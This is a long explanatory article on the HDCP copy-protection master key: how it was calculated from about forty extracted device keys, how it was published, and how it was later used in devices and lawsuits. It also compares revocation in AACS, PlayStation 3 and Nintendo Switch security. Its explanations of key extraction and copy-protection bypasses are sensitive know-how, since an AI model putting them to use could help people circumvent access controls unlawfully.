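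Ferguson's silence did not keep the flaw secret, because Crosby's and Irwin's papers were already online. He told IT World Canada that he was the first to have a complete attack, but Crosby's May note had already shown how to calculate a private key for any KSV. The law may have had more effect on later research. After hearing about Ferguson and Sklyarov, Crosby wrote that he did not expect to analyse any more such schemes unless the act changed.

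Ferguson predicted that somebody would eventually repeat his work and might put the master key on the internet. He warned that by then the industry would have paid to build HDCP into every device.

### Why did Intel keep the design?

Intel still had time to change HDCP in 2001. IT World Canada reported in August that monitors with HDCP were not yet on sale. Intel knew about Blom's work by November, since Crosby and colleagues thanked Intel and the licensor for pointing them to it. Blom had discussed the danger of colluding users from the start, so Intel's engineers probably understood the risk by then, but they may not have considered it when they designed HDCP.

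One reason was cost. The designers told Crosby and colleagues that HDCP had to fit into fewer than 10,000 gates, the basic building blocks of a chip. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure design using established methods would need just under 30,000. Players already had to check the public-key signatures on revocation lists, but screens did not, so the secure design would have added circuits to every screen.

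The saving may have been small. Princeton CITP's *HDCP*, a commentary from 2006, put the price of 10,000 gates at up to $100. A reader who designed chips replied that his company had built chips with over a million gates for less than half that. At his prices, the extra 20,000 gates would have cost less than a dollar per device. They would have cost more when Intel designed HDCP in the late 1990s, but Intel knew that chip prices were falling fast.

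The commentary argued that HDCP's real purpose was legal. Uncompressed high-definition video produced so much data that hardly anyone could afford to record it from the cable, so there was little piracy of that kind to prevent. But if the video was encrypted, a company that sold an unlicensed recorder or converter had to break the encryption, and copyright owners could sue it under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Weak encryption served that purpose just as well as strong encryption. When a reader asked why a "do not copy" mark in the signal would not have been enough, the copyright lawyer Fred von Lohmann answered that the act did not require manufacturers to obey such marks.

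Licences also gave the industry leverage over established manufacturers. To get keys, a company had to sign a contract and follow the licensor's rules on how its products handled video. In Europe, according to the EBU, the association of public broadcasters, a television needed HDCP to carry the "HD Ready" logo. A well-known brand had little to gain from selling a recorder that broke the licensor's rules, even if it was easy to build.

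Other readers of the commentary had simpler explanations. One thought manufacturers paid for just enough security to persuade the studios to release their films, because stronger security would cost more without selling more players. An engineer who had worked on several security systems blamed managers who cut the number of logic gates without understanding what they were giving up.

The limit on gates is the best documented of these reasons because the designers gave it themselves. The legal argument is an outside critic's inference, but it explains why a limit that ruled out secure methods might have seemed acceptable. If Intel and the studios relied mainly on contracts and lawsuits to control manufacturers, a flaw that let a skilled attacker forge keys was a tolerable risk, but accepting it was a poor choice if they also expected revocation to work.

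The design became harder to change once people owned HDCP devices. The 2003 specification required new devices with DVI connections to work with those built to the first version, so Intel could not replace the key agreement method without breaking that compatibility. In Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), Felten found no sign that the 2001 analysis had changed Hollywood's plans for the next generation of television.

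## How was the HDCP master key worked out, and what did its publication change?

For more than 14 years, the public did not know where the HDCP master key had come from. On 28 December 2024, segher, who had also worked on the PlayStation 3, and Wanda, a programmer who had studied Nvidia's graphics chips, said in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress that they had calculated it. They used essentially the method that Crosby and colleagues had published in 2001, which was to collect the private keys of about forty devices and solve for the table used to generate them.

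### Where the private keys came from

According to segher and Wanda, segher found the first private key, with its KSV, in a firmware update that a manufacturer had published. More turned up in other updates, "seven or eight or nine" in total, far short of the forty needed. The group considered buying a large number of Mac laptops, but could not easily get the keys out of them.

HDCP keys were easier to extract from graphics cards. In 2010 Wanda was working on nouveau, a project to write free drivers for Nvidia's chips, and had found undocumented programs that ran on small processors inside the chips. One of these processors had a security unit that decrypted the card's HDCP key when the computer started and passed it to the display circuits. The encrypted key was stored in a separate memory chip on the card.

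Ordinary software could not read the security unit's built-in secrets, but it could use them in calculations whose results gradually revealed them. These secrets were the same in every chip of the design, and Nvidia had not tied the encryption of the HDCP key to the individual card, so breaking one chip let the group decrypt the HDCP key on any similar card. Nvidia had already fixed the flaw in later chips, so the method worked only on one cheap graphics chip and two motherboard chips with built-in graphics.

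The PlayStation 3 hacker bushing bought about 45 of the cheap cards from the American online shop Newegg. The group extracted the keys and returned the cards. Newegg refunded the price on the day of the return, and the group made a profit, so the price must have risen since the purchase.

Buying forty-five devices was sensible. Crosby and colleagues estimated that this many random devices would very probably include a suitable forty, and the keys from the firmware updates gave the group some margin.

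Only the participants have described these events, and nobody else can confirm how many cards they bought or what the shop refunded. The technical part is easier to check, because anyone with one of the old cards can test for the flaw.

### Why more than one table works

The group then had to recover the table from the private keys. As with Irwin's equations, a few bits of each number remained undetermined, because the arithmetic is modular and every KSV has exactly twenty ones.

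The small table from the previous section has the same problem. Each of its KSVs has two ones, so however an attacker adds and subtracts them, the digits of the result add up to an even number. He can never reach 1000, which would give him the first row by itself. The closest he can get is 2000, which gives him twice the first row. The first number in that row is 3, and all sums are modulo 16, so he learns that twice the number is 6. But 11 also fits, because twice 11 is 22, which is 6 modulo 16.

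Either choice works, as long as the attacker treats the whole column the same way. In the earlier example, the player 1010 and the screen 0101 added the entries 7, 12, 11 and 13 to get 43, which leaves 11 when divided by 16. If he adds 8 to every number in column 2, the entries become 15, 12, 19 and 13, and their sum, 59, also leaves 11. Every player's KSV selects two rows, so the change adds either 0 or 16 to any total. Adding 8 to a whole row works for the same reason. He can also add 4 to every number in the table, because each total covers four entries and so rises by 16.

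In the real system, a KSV selects twenty rows, a multiple of 4, so segher could add any constant to the top two binary digits of every number in a column without changing any total. Each total covers 400 entries, a multiple of 16, so he could also add a constant to the top four digits of every number in the table. Combining these changes gives 256 equivalent tables in the small system and 2^160 in the real one, and the group needed only one of them.

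The choice of table could still have exposed the group. A program that solves the equations has to fill in the undetermined digits, and the values it uses may depend on which private keys it started with. segher feared that someone could work backwards from these values to the keys. The licensor could then have found out which manufacturer had received them, and perhaps who had bought the cards. He therefore filled the undetermined digits with random numbers. His slide shows a random number generator that starts from the fixed value 42, so anyone who guessed this and knew the rest of his program could have reproduced those numbers.

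By comparing the published table with the original, Intel could also have learned that somebody had probably calculated the key. Because of the filler, a calculated table would almost certainly have differed from the original in its top digits while still producing working keys. A copy stolen from the licensor would have matched exactly, unless the thief had disguised it in the same way. In public, Intel described a different test. TechSpot quotes a spokesperson who said that the company could use the published table to "generate valid device keys".

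### From WikiLeaks to Pastebin

The group wanted to publish the table anonymously. It approached WikiLeaks, which declined because this was not really its mission. segher and Wanda thought that was reasonable.

They then put the table on Pastebin, a website where anyone can post text anonymously. In the post, they asked readers to copy it and explained in a few lines how to calculate keys for players and screens. A link spread on Twitter. Engadget reported the find on 14 September 2010, and a user copied the article to a video forum under the title *HDCP 'master key' supposedly released, unlocks HDTV copy protection permanently*.

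People first argued about whether a master key existed. Techdirt's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key Is Out* describes a reader who had written a book on copy protection and insisted that there was no such key, because Hollywood would never have accepted HDCP if there were one. Intel settled the matter on Thursday 16 September, when its spokesman Tom Waldrop confirmed that the numbers could authenticate a device, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*.

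Intel said it did not know who had posted the master key or how they had obtained it. An insider could have copied the key, an intruder could have stolen it, or somebody could have calculated it. Engadget pointed to the third possibility, citing Niels Ferguson's 2001 claim that the keys of fewer than fifty devices would be enough to calculate the master key.

If segher and Wanda's account is true, no security measure at Intel or the licensor could have kept the master key secret, because the devices on sale already contained enough information to calculate it. Had an employee taken the key instead, the companies could have blamed their own security and improved it.

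### The link to the PlayStation 3

Both segher and bushing worked on the HDCP and PlayStation 3 keys. On 29 December 2010, about three and a half months after the Pastebin post, they helped present fail0verflow's work on the PlayStation 3. The slides by bushing and colleagues contain two hints about HDCP.

The first is a note under the slide that introduces the speakers. It says that their most famous project had appeared in the press earlier that year and was "the full reconstruction of the $REDACTED". HDCP fits this description, but the note is too vague to prove the connection.

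The second appears on a slide about the PlayStation 3's loaders. The slide shows eight numbers under the label "Obtained AES keys". These match, in order, the first number on each of the first eight printed lines of the HDCP table in the slides that segher and Wanda used in 2024. Each has only 56 bits, the length that HDCP uses. AES, a standard encryption method, uses keys of at least 128 bits, so these cannot be AES keys. fail0verflow had decided not to publish the PlayStation 3 keys, so the speakers probably used the HDCP numbers as a substitute and a private joke.

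The match shows that the speakers were alluding to HDCP 14 years before segher and Wanda told their story, which makes it much less likely that the two invented it later. It does not prove that the speakers had calculated the table, because by then anyone could copy it from Pastebin.

The projects overlapped only partly. Wanda was not one of the named speakers in 2010, and the 2024 slides do not mention the other two, marcan and Sven Peter.

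The HDCP hackers published the whole table anonymously, whereas the PlayStation 3 hackers explained their method in public but withheld the keys. Fear of legal trouble could explain both the anonymity and the withheld keys.

### What people expected in September 2010

Intel expected its licensees to keep using HDCP and expected the law to deal with any unauthorised device. Waldrop also told Dark Reading that Intel did not believe anyone could use the master key in software alone.

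Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted a forecast of a black market in which "shady hardware makers, perhaps in China" might eventually sell cards for copying protected video. Edward Felten thought consumers would notice very little. In his view, HDCP's main practical effect had been to make people's equipment more likely to be incompatible with their televisions.

Two of Schneier's readers independently suggested building such hardware with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure, and one of them estimated that a card built around it would cost $300 to $500. Another reader predicted a usable software decrypter within six months, though not one that would work at normal viewing speed.

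One reader calculated that a recorder on the cable would have to store about 170 megabytes of uncompressed high-definition video and sound a second, or about 1.2 terabytes for a two-hour film. Several readers pointed out that pirates had little reason to try, because they already knew how to copy the compressed film from a Blu-ray disc.

### A decryption device for under $250

Fourteen months after the leak, Benno Lomb, a final-year student in Germany, and his professor, Tim Güneysu, tested how hard it was to build hardware with the master key. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011), Intel had said that using the key to make a compatible chip would be very complex and expensive. Lomb and Güneysu instead bought a ready-made FPGA board with video sockets and programmed it to handle HDCP.

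Lomb and Güneysu (2011), in *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware*, reported that a board placed between a Blu-ray player and a screen could connect an unlicensed monitor to a protected player, extract the session keys and decrypt the video as it played. The equipment cost less than $250. It handled 720p and 1080i, which are below the best that Blu-ray offers.

Intel was therefore wrong about the difficulty, at least for ordinary high-definition video. Its statement about software was more accurate, because Lomb and Güneysu needed special hardware, an FPGA, to keep up with the video. But an FPGA's configuration is a file, so anyone who gets it working can send it to others with the same board.

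The university expected the device to be of little interest to pirates, who had simpler methods. It saw a more serious danger for public authorities and the military, where a spy might tap the cable to a screen displaying secret information.

### NeTV, a use without decryption

The American hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang used the master key in NeTV, a small box that connects between a player and a television and lays a web page over the picture without copying the video. A viewer could, for example, watch a political debate with a line of Twitter messages they chose across the screen.

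An ordinary manufacturer would have had trouble selling such a box. Overlaying one picture on another normally requires decrypted video. bunnie (2011), in *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*, says the licensor was very reluctant to approve these devices because a hacker could have converted one into a tool for removing HDCP.

NeTV adds a web page to the picture without decrypting the film. It reads the KSVs that the player and the television exchange, then uses the master key to calculate both devices' private keys and, from these, the total they share. This lets it run the HDCP cipher in step with the player. Where the web page should appear, NeTV replaces the player's encrypted pixels with encrypted pixels from the page, and it passes the rest of the film through still encrypted. The television decrypts everything it receives and shows the combined picture.

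The substitution works because HDCP encrypts each pixel separately and the television hardly checks whether the picture has changed on the way. Strict checking would be impractical because HDMI cables introduce many small errors that viewers never notice. NeTV also does not have to keep repeating the key calculation, because a given player and television always arrive at the same total. It stores that total and briefly interrupts the connection only if the player or television has changed.

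bunnie built a legal argument on this design. He argued that Section 1201 does not apply to NeTV, because a box that never decrypts the film does not circumvent anything. He added that a lawful and commercially useful product makes it harder to treat the master key itself as a circumvention tool, as Sony had treated the metldr keys.

His first point is stronger than his second. The box cannot create an HDCP connection and works only between a genuine player and a genuine screen. His second point, lawful commercial use, is a good answer to the claim that a tool has hardly any purpose except circumvention. But the law separately forbids tools designed or marketed mainly for circumvention, so a person who offered customers the master key for decrypting films might still break the law, regardless of how bunnie uses it. NeTV's design is also public, and the device already calculates the total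 needed for decryption, so a skilled user could probably adapt it.

The licensor could not revoke NeTV either, because the box has no KSV of its own. The only KSVs in use belong to the customer's player and television.

### Did the master key create a market in strippers?

A stripper is a box that a player accepts as a licensed screen. It decrypts the video and sends it on unprotected. Some customers use one to copy films, while others only want to connect an old monitor or projector that lacks HDCP.

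Devices that removed HDCP were on sale before the master key leaked. Engadget's article of 14 September 2010 mentioned two, HDfury2 and DVIMAGIC, that had "been around for a while". One of Schneier's readers said he owned a $25 switch that removed HDCP. Another doubted that such cheap devices were widely available and knew of only one product that removed HDCP properly, apart from one that produced an analogue signal.

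An HDCP stripper, a device that removes the encryption, needs only one private key that players accept, and its maker can use a licensed receiver chip that already contains one. The master key becomes useful only if the licensor revokes that key and the maker needs a replacement. One of Schneier's readers thought replacing revoked keys was the leak's main benefit for strippers, because the licensor tended to revoke their keys.

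There is little evidence that manufacturers used the master key this way. Digital Content Protection, the licensor, and Warner Bros. sued a maker of such boxes in 2015, but their *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) did not mention the master key. It referred to secret device keys "held only by HDCP-compliant devices", five years after the table for calculating them had become public. The plaintiffs had a reason to leave out the leak, since they needed to persuade the court that HDCP effectively controlled access to films. Strippers did continue to sell, as the pessimists had predicted, but they might have done so without the leak.

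### LegendSky and Ace Deal

In November 2015, pirated copies of 4K videos from Netflix and Amazon appeared online. 4K has four times as many pixels as ordinary high definition, and services had protected it well until then. Nobody had established how the pirates made the copies, according to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection "Stripper"*, but people suspected boxes sold under the name HDFury.

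Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, the boxes' Chinese maker, in New York on 31 December. Of the 14 products they listed, only the HDFury Integral handled HDCP 2.2, the newer version used for 4K. The plaintiffs said they had tested three of the products, including the Integral, and that each output decrypted video without re-encrypting it.

LegendSky denied stripping HDCP. According to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims*, the company answered that its boxes only converted newer versions of HDCP to older ones, such as 1.4, so that equipment of different ages could work together. It said that the licensor's agreement allowed this and that Netflix, Disney, NBC and CBS had bought its boxes. It also sued the plaintiffs for defamation and monopolisation.

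The two descriptions of the boxes conflict, and LegendSky's advertising supports the plaintiffs. According to the complaint, the company's website offered customers a way to "Display HDCP 2.2 Content with Non-Compliant Devices". LegendSky also claimed on the site that it had received HDCP membership as soon as it paid the annual fee. The plaintiffs replied that the company had no licence to sell these products.

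Even if LegendSky's account was correct, its boxes weakened the protection. Anyone can calculate working keys for HDCP 1.4 from the table on Pastebin, so a customer who converted a film from HDCP 2.2 to 1.4 could decrypt it with the master key and fast enough hardware. This may be the clearest way the 2010 leak affected films that used the newer scheme.

The parties settled in spring 2016, dropped all their claims, and did not publish the terms. TechRaptor reports that LegendSky told customers it was withdrawing several products because of the settlement, but these converted digital video to analogue signals and had nothing to do with 4K. The devices that had prompted the lawsuit stayed on sale. TorrentFreak (2016) later wrote that LegendSky had "successfully argued" its case, which overstates the outcome, because no court had ruled on the argument.

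A second lawsuit went better for the plaintiffs. Ace Deal, a California shop, admitted violating their rights by selling 2,078 HDCP strippers. It accepted a permanent ban and agreed to pay $5.25 million, or about $2,500 per device. TorrentFreak doubted that such a small company would pay.

Intel was right that legal remedies existed. They removed a small American seller from the market, but LegendSky, in China, kept its 4K products and had Hollywood companies among its customers. Intel was also right about its licensees. It counted several hundred in 2010, and the licensor reported more than 550 in 2015.

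### How HDCP 2 replaced the table

HDCP 2 replaces the old key agreement with a scheme that, according to Synopsys' *HDCP 2.2* (2015), is based on the public-key method RSA. Every screen has its own pair of RSA keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key, which stays in the screen.

When the owner connects the devices, the screen sends the player its public key and the licensor's signature. The player checks the signature, chooses a random secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it to the screen. The screen decrypts the secret, and both devices derive their later keys from it.

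Digital Content Protection's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification Rev2.2* (2023) lists further steps. Pairing lets two devices reuse their secret the next time they connect. In the locality check, the player measures how quickly the screen responds, to make sure it is nearby and not across the internet. The devices then exchange a session key for the video.

The 2001 attack does not work against HDCP 2, because the RSA key pairs do not come from a common table. An attacker who extracts the private keys from forty screens can't use them to calculate another. If he builds a recorder with one of those keys, the licensor can revoke it. Anyone who had the licensor's signing key could approve new screens, so the system now depends on keeping that key secret, but opening screens does not reveal it.

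### Attacks on HDCP 2

The cryptographer Matthew Green examined the new version, HDCP 2.1, in 2012 and found that it had serious flaws of its own. He wrote in *a note on missing post* (2012) that he had expected to find only a few bad habits to make fun of. He thought at the time that few products used version 2, mainly those that send video wirelessly.

Green (2012), in *Reposted*, credits Alon Ziv, of the security company Discretix, with having already discovered a problem with the locality check. He credits Martin Kaiser with confirming another flaw by experiment on a Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone. This second flaw concerned what Green calls the master secret, a number that one pair of devices shares, which is unrelated to the master key of HDCP 1.x.

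Green withdrew his article for about three weeks to give manufacturers time to fix their products, and the licensor published version 2.2 during that time. This went much better than in 2001, when Intel kept its design despite the warnings. The 2012 flaws were probably easier to fix, since the licensor could change the affected steps and keep the basic method of agreeing on a key.

Converters such as LegendSky's are harder to deal with because they do not have to break the encryption in HDCP 2.2. A player that accepts the converter as a legitimate device sends it the film, and the converter's maker decides what the converter does with it. The licensor can revoke such a device if it can identify the device's key, but it also has to distinguish the device from converters that licensed companies use lawfully.

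### Older screens and the position in 2026

HDCP 2 did not remove HDCP 1.x from people's homes. Many newer players support both versions, so that they still work with older televisions. In 2011, Ruhr-Universität Bochum predicted that this compatibility would keep the old weakness alive for years. What the master key exposes depends on which version the two devices use:

| Connection | Typical version | Can the master key expose the video? |
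|---|---|---|
| older player and older screen | 1.x | yes |
| newer player and older screen, high definition | 1.x | yes |
| newer player and newer screen, protected 4K | 2.2 or later | no |
| the same, with a converter to 1.4 in between | 2.2, then 1.4 | yes, after the converter |

Film companies can protect new material by requiring HDCP 2.2 and blocking playback on older screens that lack it. Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. called HDCP 2.2 the only widely adopted protection for 4K video sent to a display. People with older televisions can't watch the protected material on them, and LegendSky advertised to these customers. A similar rule for ordinary high definition would have cut off far more working televisions.

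In the summary of their 2024 talk, segher and Wanda write that anyone with the master key can make keys that work with "any HDCP device". This is true wherever both devices accept version 1.x, but not for a connection that requires version 2.2. The licensor's price list includes version 1.x keys, so manufacturers can keep making devices that accept them.

A television that supports only HDCP 1.x will accept the same calculated keys in 2026 as it did in 2010.

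## Why can a secret shared by millions of devices not be revoked?

Sony regained some control of the PlayStation 3 after its keys became public, but the licensor of HDCP could do very little about televisions already in people's homes. This was partly because they had lost different kinds of secret.

A leaked signing key lets outsiders produce software that devices accept as the maker's. To stop forgeries on the PlayStation 3, Sony had to replace the verification keys in its consoles. It could send the new keys openly because verification keys aren't secret.

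Every PlayStation 3 contained the same decryption keys for its loaders, because every console had to read the same files. Once such a key leaked, anyone who had it could download Sony's files and decrypt them on a PC, so making consoles reject the key would not have helped. Sony could only stop using the key for new files, and to do that it needed a replacement that every console could obtain.

The licensor computes the keys of individual devices from the HDCP master key. No player or television stores the master key, but an attacker can calculate it from the private keys of about forty devices. Whoever has it can imitate any device, so blocking individual keys doesn't help.

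### Four conditions for revocation

Whether a maker can revoke a leaked secret depends on four conditions:

- The maker can change the part of the device that uses the secret.
- The device's owner lets the maker change it.
- Honest devices can receive a new secret that the attacker cannot also read.
- The maker and its customers can give up the old products and content that depend on the old secret.

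A bank whose website's signing key leaks can replace it with little trouble. The bank makes the new key on its own server, so the private half never has to be sent anywhere. Browsers mostly update themselves, and nobody needs the old certificate.

Sony and the HDCP licensor were in a worse position:

| Condition | PlayStation 3 signing keys | PlayStation 3 loader keys | HDCP master key |
|---|---|---|---|
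| The maker can change the part that uses the secret | yes for most programs, no for metldr | no for metldr and bootldr | rarely |
| The owner allows it | only by installing updates | only by installing updates | usually only by buying new equipment |
| Honest devices can get a secret the attacker cannot read | not needed | no, once the bootldr key had leaked | no |
| Old products and content can be given up | not needed if new firmware lists the approved old games | no | only for new formats such as 4K |

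The main obstacle to revoking the signing keys was updating the code that checks signatures. Sony could not change metldr, and some owners refused firmware 3.56. In December 2010, bushing and colleagues told their audience that the chain of trust was "already broken for all sold consoles". This was true for anyone prepared to rewrite a console's flash memory, but Sony's updates stopped the easier attacks.

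The obstacle to replacing the loader keys was delivering a new secret to the consoles. For about 19 months, Sony relied on the bootldr key, a shared secret already in every console. After that key leaked too, older consoles had no other shared secret that Sony could use.

Sony could in theory have encrypted each update separately for every console, using a key unique to that console. This would not have helped for long, because an attacker could buy a console, install the update and try to extract the new shared secret from it. Extracting the secret from even the least secure device would expose it for all of them.

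HDCP had the same difficulty with both players and televisions. Some devices might have been able to take new keys, since segher found his first private keys in manufacturers' firmware updates. But private keys made from the new and old tables would not produce the same total, so an updated player would not work with a television that still had its old key, and the owner would have had to update both. Even then, an attacker could have extracted the keys from about forty updated devices and calculated the new table.

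### How a Blu-ray disc shuts out a player

Makers can still revoke some leaked keys. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which encrypts films on Blu-ray discs, lets its licensor, AACS LA, revoke a single player's leaked keys, even if no player ever goes online.

A disc player may receive nothing from outside except discs. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001), call such a device a stateless receiver. It cannot keep track of earlier messages, so it has to work with its factory keys and the contents of the current disc. The disc itself therefore has to exclude any player whose keys have leaked.

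Cryptographers call the general technique broadcast encryption. One sender encrypts a message for a large audience so that only chosen members can read it. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019) describes how this works for films. Each player gets a set of secret device keys at manufacture. Each disc carries a header, the Media Key Block, with one or more encrypted copies of a media key. A player that can decrypt any of the copies uses the media key to unlock the disc's title keys, then uses those to decrypt the film.

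### A tree of eight players

Suppose there are only eight players. The licensor groups them into four pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8), then combines the pairs into two groups of four (1 to 4 and 5 to 8), and combines those into one group of eight. It assigns a random key to every group and every single player, 15 keys in all.

Each player stores the key for every group it belongs to. Player 3 has four keys, for {3}, {3, 4}, {1 to 4} and {1 to 8}. At first the licensor encrypts the media key once on each disc, with the key for {1 to 8}.

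Then somebody extracts and publishes player 3's four keys. The licensor can no longer use any of them on new discs, so it covers the other seven players with the largest groups that leave out player 3, which are {1, 2}, {4} and {5 to 8}. New discs carry three encrypted copies of the media key, one for each group. Player 6 decrypts the copy for {5 to 8}, and player 4 decrypts the copy for {4} with a key that only it holds. Neither player 3 nor anyone who copied its keys can decrypt any of the three copies.

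### One encryption instead of three

Naor and colleagues call this simple version the complete subtree method. AACS uses a more efficient method from the same paper, called subset difference, which needs only one encryption to shut out player 3.

Each of its groups contains all the players in one part of the tree except those in a smaller part of it. For example, the group "all eight except player 3" has a key that every player except player 3 can calculate, so one encrypted copy of the media key is enough for all seven.

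A player belongs to too many of these groups to store all their keys, so it stores a few values and calculates the keys from them. A one-way calculation turns the value at any point in the tree into the values for the two branches below it, and nobody can practically run it backwards. For groups that leave out part of the whole tree, player 6 stores the values for the largest branches that do not include it: {1 to 4}, {7, 8} and {5}. From the value for {1 to 4} it calculates the value for {3, 4}, and from that the value for {3}, which yields the key for "all eight except player 3". Player 3 stores the values for {5 to 8}, {1, 2} and {4}. None of these is above {3} in the tree, so player 3 cannot calculate the key that excludes it.

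The table compares the methods for a few cases:

| Players shut out | Groups in the complete subtree method | Encryptions with complete subtree | Encryptions with subset difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | {1 to 8} | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | {1, 2}, {4}, {5 to 8} | 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | {1, 2}, {5 to 8} | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | {1, 2}, {4}, {5}, {7, 8} | 4 | 2 |

Subset difference saves more encryptions in a large system. AACS device numbers have 31 binary digits, enough for about 2.1 billion players. In a full tree of that size, the complete subtree method would need 31 encryptions to shut out one player, whereas subset difference still needs one. However, subset difference requires each player to store more data. In the small tree, a player stores seven values instead of four keys. In the large one, it stores 497 values instead of 32 keys, according to the formulas of Naor and colleagues.

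Excluding many players at once takes an average of 1.28 encryptions per player, according to AACS LA, and each encrypted copy takes up 16 bytes. Excluding 10,000 players scattered around the tree would therefore take up about 205 kilobytes of an ordinary Blu-ray disc's 25 gigabytes. If the licensor gives one manufacturer's players neighbouring places in the tree, it can exclude all of them with almost as little data as it needs to exclude one, as with players 3 and 4 in the table.

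The tree also avoids the weakness that broke HDCP. Naor and colleagues require that excluded players learn nothing about the message even if they pool all their keys. The starting values in different parts of the AACS tree are random and unrelated, so keys extracted from forty players do not reveal how to make keys for others, and the licensor can revoke all forty.

A player excluded by AACS lacks a number it needs, so AACS, unlike HDCP's revocation lists, does not depend on a player to refuse anything. The other players already have secrets that the attacker doesn't. The licensor therefore does not have to change the players, persuade their owners or deliver new keys.

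### Why this protects only new discs

The licensor cannot change the headers on discs already in shops and homes, so revocation protects only new discs. In the example, player 3's leaked keys will always open every disc that the licensor made for all eight players.

Revocation also affects the owner of the real player 3, which can still play old films but cannot calculate the media key for new ones. AACS LA lets the manufacturer decide how the player responds, and suggests a diagnostic code for a service technician. It also allows several players to share one set of device keys. If those keys leak from one player, AACS LA has to shut out every player that shares them, including those whose owners had nothing to do with the leak.

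The attacker can also keep the player's keys secret. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, explains that he can use them to extract a film's title key, which lets anyone with the same disc decrypt the film. Shutting out the player later doesn't affect the title key, because that key belongs to the film. If the attacker publishes only title keys, AACS LA may not know which player to shut out.

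AACS has a countermeasure called traitor tracing. Parts of a film exist in several slightly different versions, and different players decrypt different ones, so a pirated copy contains clues to which player produced it. In a 2007 talk on AACS at the Chaos Communication Congress, a speaker from the Electronic Frontier Foundation said the difference could be as small as a twinkle in a character's eye, and warned that a large group of pirates might combine their versions and make innocent owners look guilty.

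Earlier that year, users of the news site Digg had spread an AACS processing key, one of the group keys that unlock a media key. AACS LA demanded that websites remove it, and people responded by posting it more widely. AACS LA could stop using the key on later discs, but anybody who had copied it could still unlock the discs that relied on it.

Attackers then targeted the new headers. According to the same talk, SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold disc-copying software, was breaking new Media Key Blocks faster than AACS LA could issue them, and every few months someone obtained another of the keys that let PC software communicate with a disc drive. The talk shows that a maker may be able to revoke keys and still fall behind attackers. However, the speaker opposed copy protection and described only the system's early years, so the talk is not evidence of how well AACS worked later.

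Even short-lived protection can help a film studio. Freedom to Tinker describes how studios try to earn more from the keenest fans at first and sell to everyone else later. A header that resists attack for the first few weeks of a film's release could protect some of its most valuable sales. When SlySoft broke a new header before the discs reached the shops, the header protected none of those sales.

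AACS also has root secrets. The licensor keeps the values from which it calculates the players' keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's speaker listed a leak of the licensor's secrets among the few things that could break AACS permanently, though he thought it unlikely. Players check Media Key Blocks with a stored verification key from AACS LA. AACS can recover when a player's keys leak, but the licensor's secrets need the same protection as Sony's signing keys.

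### The Nintendo Switch and a second root of trust

Nintendo faced the problem of a fixed root of trust in 2018, a year after it released the Switch console. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) reported a flaw in the boot ROM of the console's processor, Nvidia's Tegra X1. In one recovery mode, the boot ROM copied as much data as a computer connected by USB requested, without checking that the data would fit. fail0verflow had exploited a similar mistake in the PlayStation 3's lv2ldr, but Sony could update lv2ldr.

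On the Switch, the attacker's code ran before the processor blocked access to its secrets, so it could read the keys in the fuses and start any software. Temkin decided to publish because another group had apparently found the same or an equivalent flaw and planned to sell an exploit for it.

Nvidia had provided a way to correct the boot ROM with small patches held in fuses. But when a factory burns the fuse that marks a device as ready for sale, it also blocks access to the patch fuses. This is a sensible defence against tampering, but it meant Temkin could propose no fix for consoles already sold. Shaikh, in *New Nintendo Switch Units Can't Be Exploited via the "Fusée Gelée" Hack*, puts the number of affected consoles at well over 15 million. Only new chips could fix the flaw, and HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* reports that consoles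 with a corrected boot ROM had reached shops.

Nintendo nevertheless tried to secure the older consoles. An attacker who controlled the start-up process could calculate every key that the start-up software could, so Nintendo needed a secret in a part of the chip that the attacker did not control. It chose the TSEC, a small security processor inside the Tegra. According to *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (hexkyz and SciresM, 2021), the TSEC mainly handles HDCP keys. It contains secrets that the rest of the chip cannot read, and in its most secure mode it runs only code that Nvidia has signed.

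The Switch already used the TSEC to calculate a key unique to each console. According to Switchbrew, a technical reference for hobbyists, update 6.2.0 in November 2018 also began using TSEC keys to derive the secrets that protect the firmware. In principle, consoles running official firmware could now calculate a new key that attackers could not, even though Nintendo had no way to deliver a new secret directly.

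The new arrangement held for only a few days, though some observers had expected cracking it to take weeks. Neowin's *Nintendo's solution to Switch bootROM hardware exploit has been cracked* (2018) quotes a hacker who announced on 23 November that 6.2.0 had been cracked and posted hashes of the new keys. A hash lets others confirm later that someone had a key, without revealing the key itself.

Researchers later broke the TSEC more deeply. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) describes a chain of attacks that gave the researchers control over what ran in a high-security mode of a secure co-processor. The TSEC belongs to the same family of Nvidia processors from which Wanda had helped extract HDCP keys in 2010. Nvidia had corrected the flaws used then, but segher and Wanda report that an attack on the newer version's secret ROM, the code that checks signatures, broke it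 too.

Nintendo had switched from relying on one fixed part of the chip to relying on another. All the consoles download the same firmware, so they must all derive the same master key, and a hacker who extracts it from one console has the key for all of them.

### One security chip for a whole product line

Industrial equipment can have the same problem as a console. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, cites both the Switch and Siemens's S7-1500 controllers, which are small computers that run machinery. Every controller in the series contains the same cryptographic material, which its security chip uses to generate the keys that decrypt its firmware.

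An attacker could remove the chip from one controller and use it to produce altered firmware that a different controller would accept. The attacker would not need to read the key, because the chip would do the calculations, much as the PlayStation 3's isolated cores decrypted Sony's files for fail0verflow.

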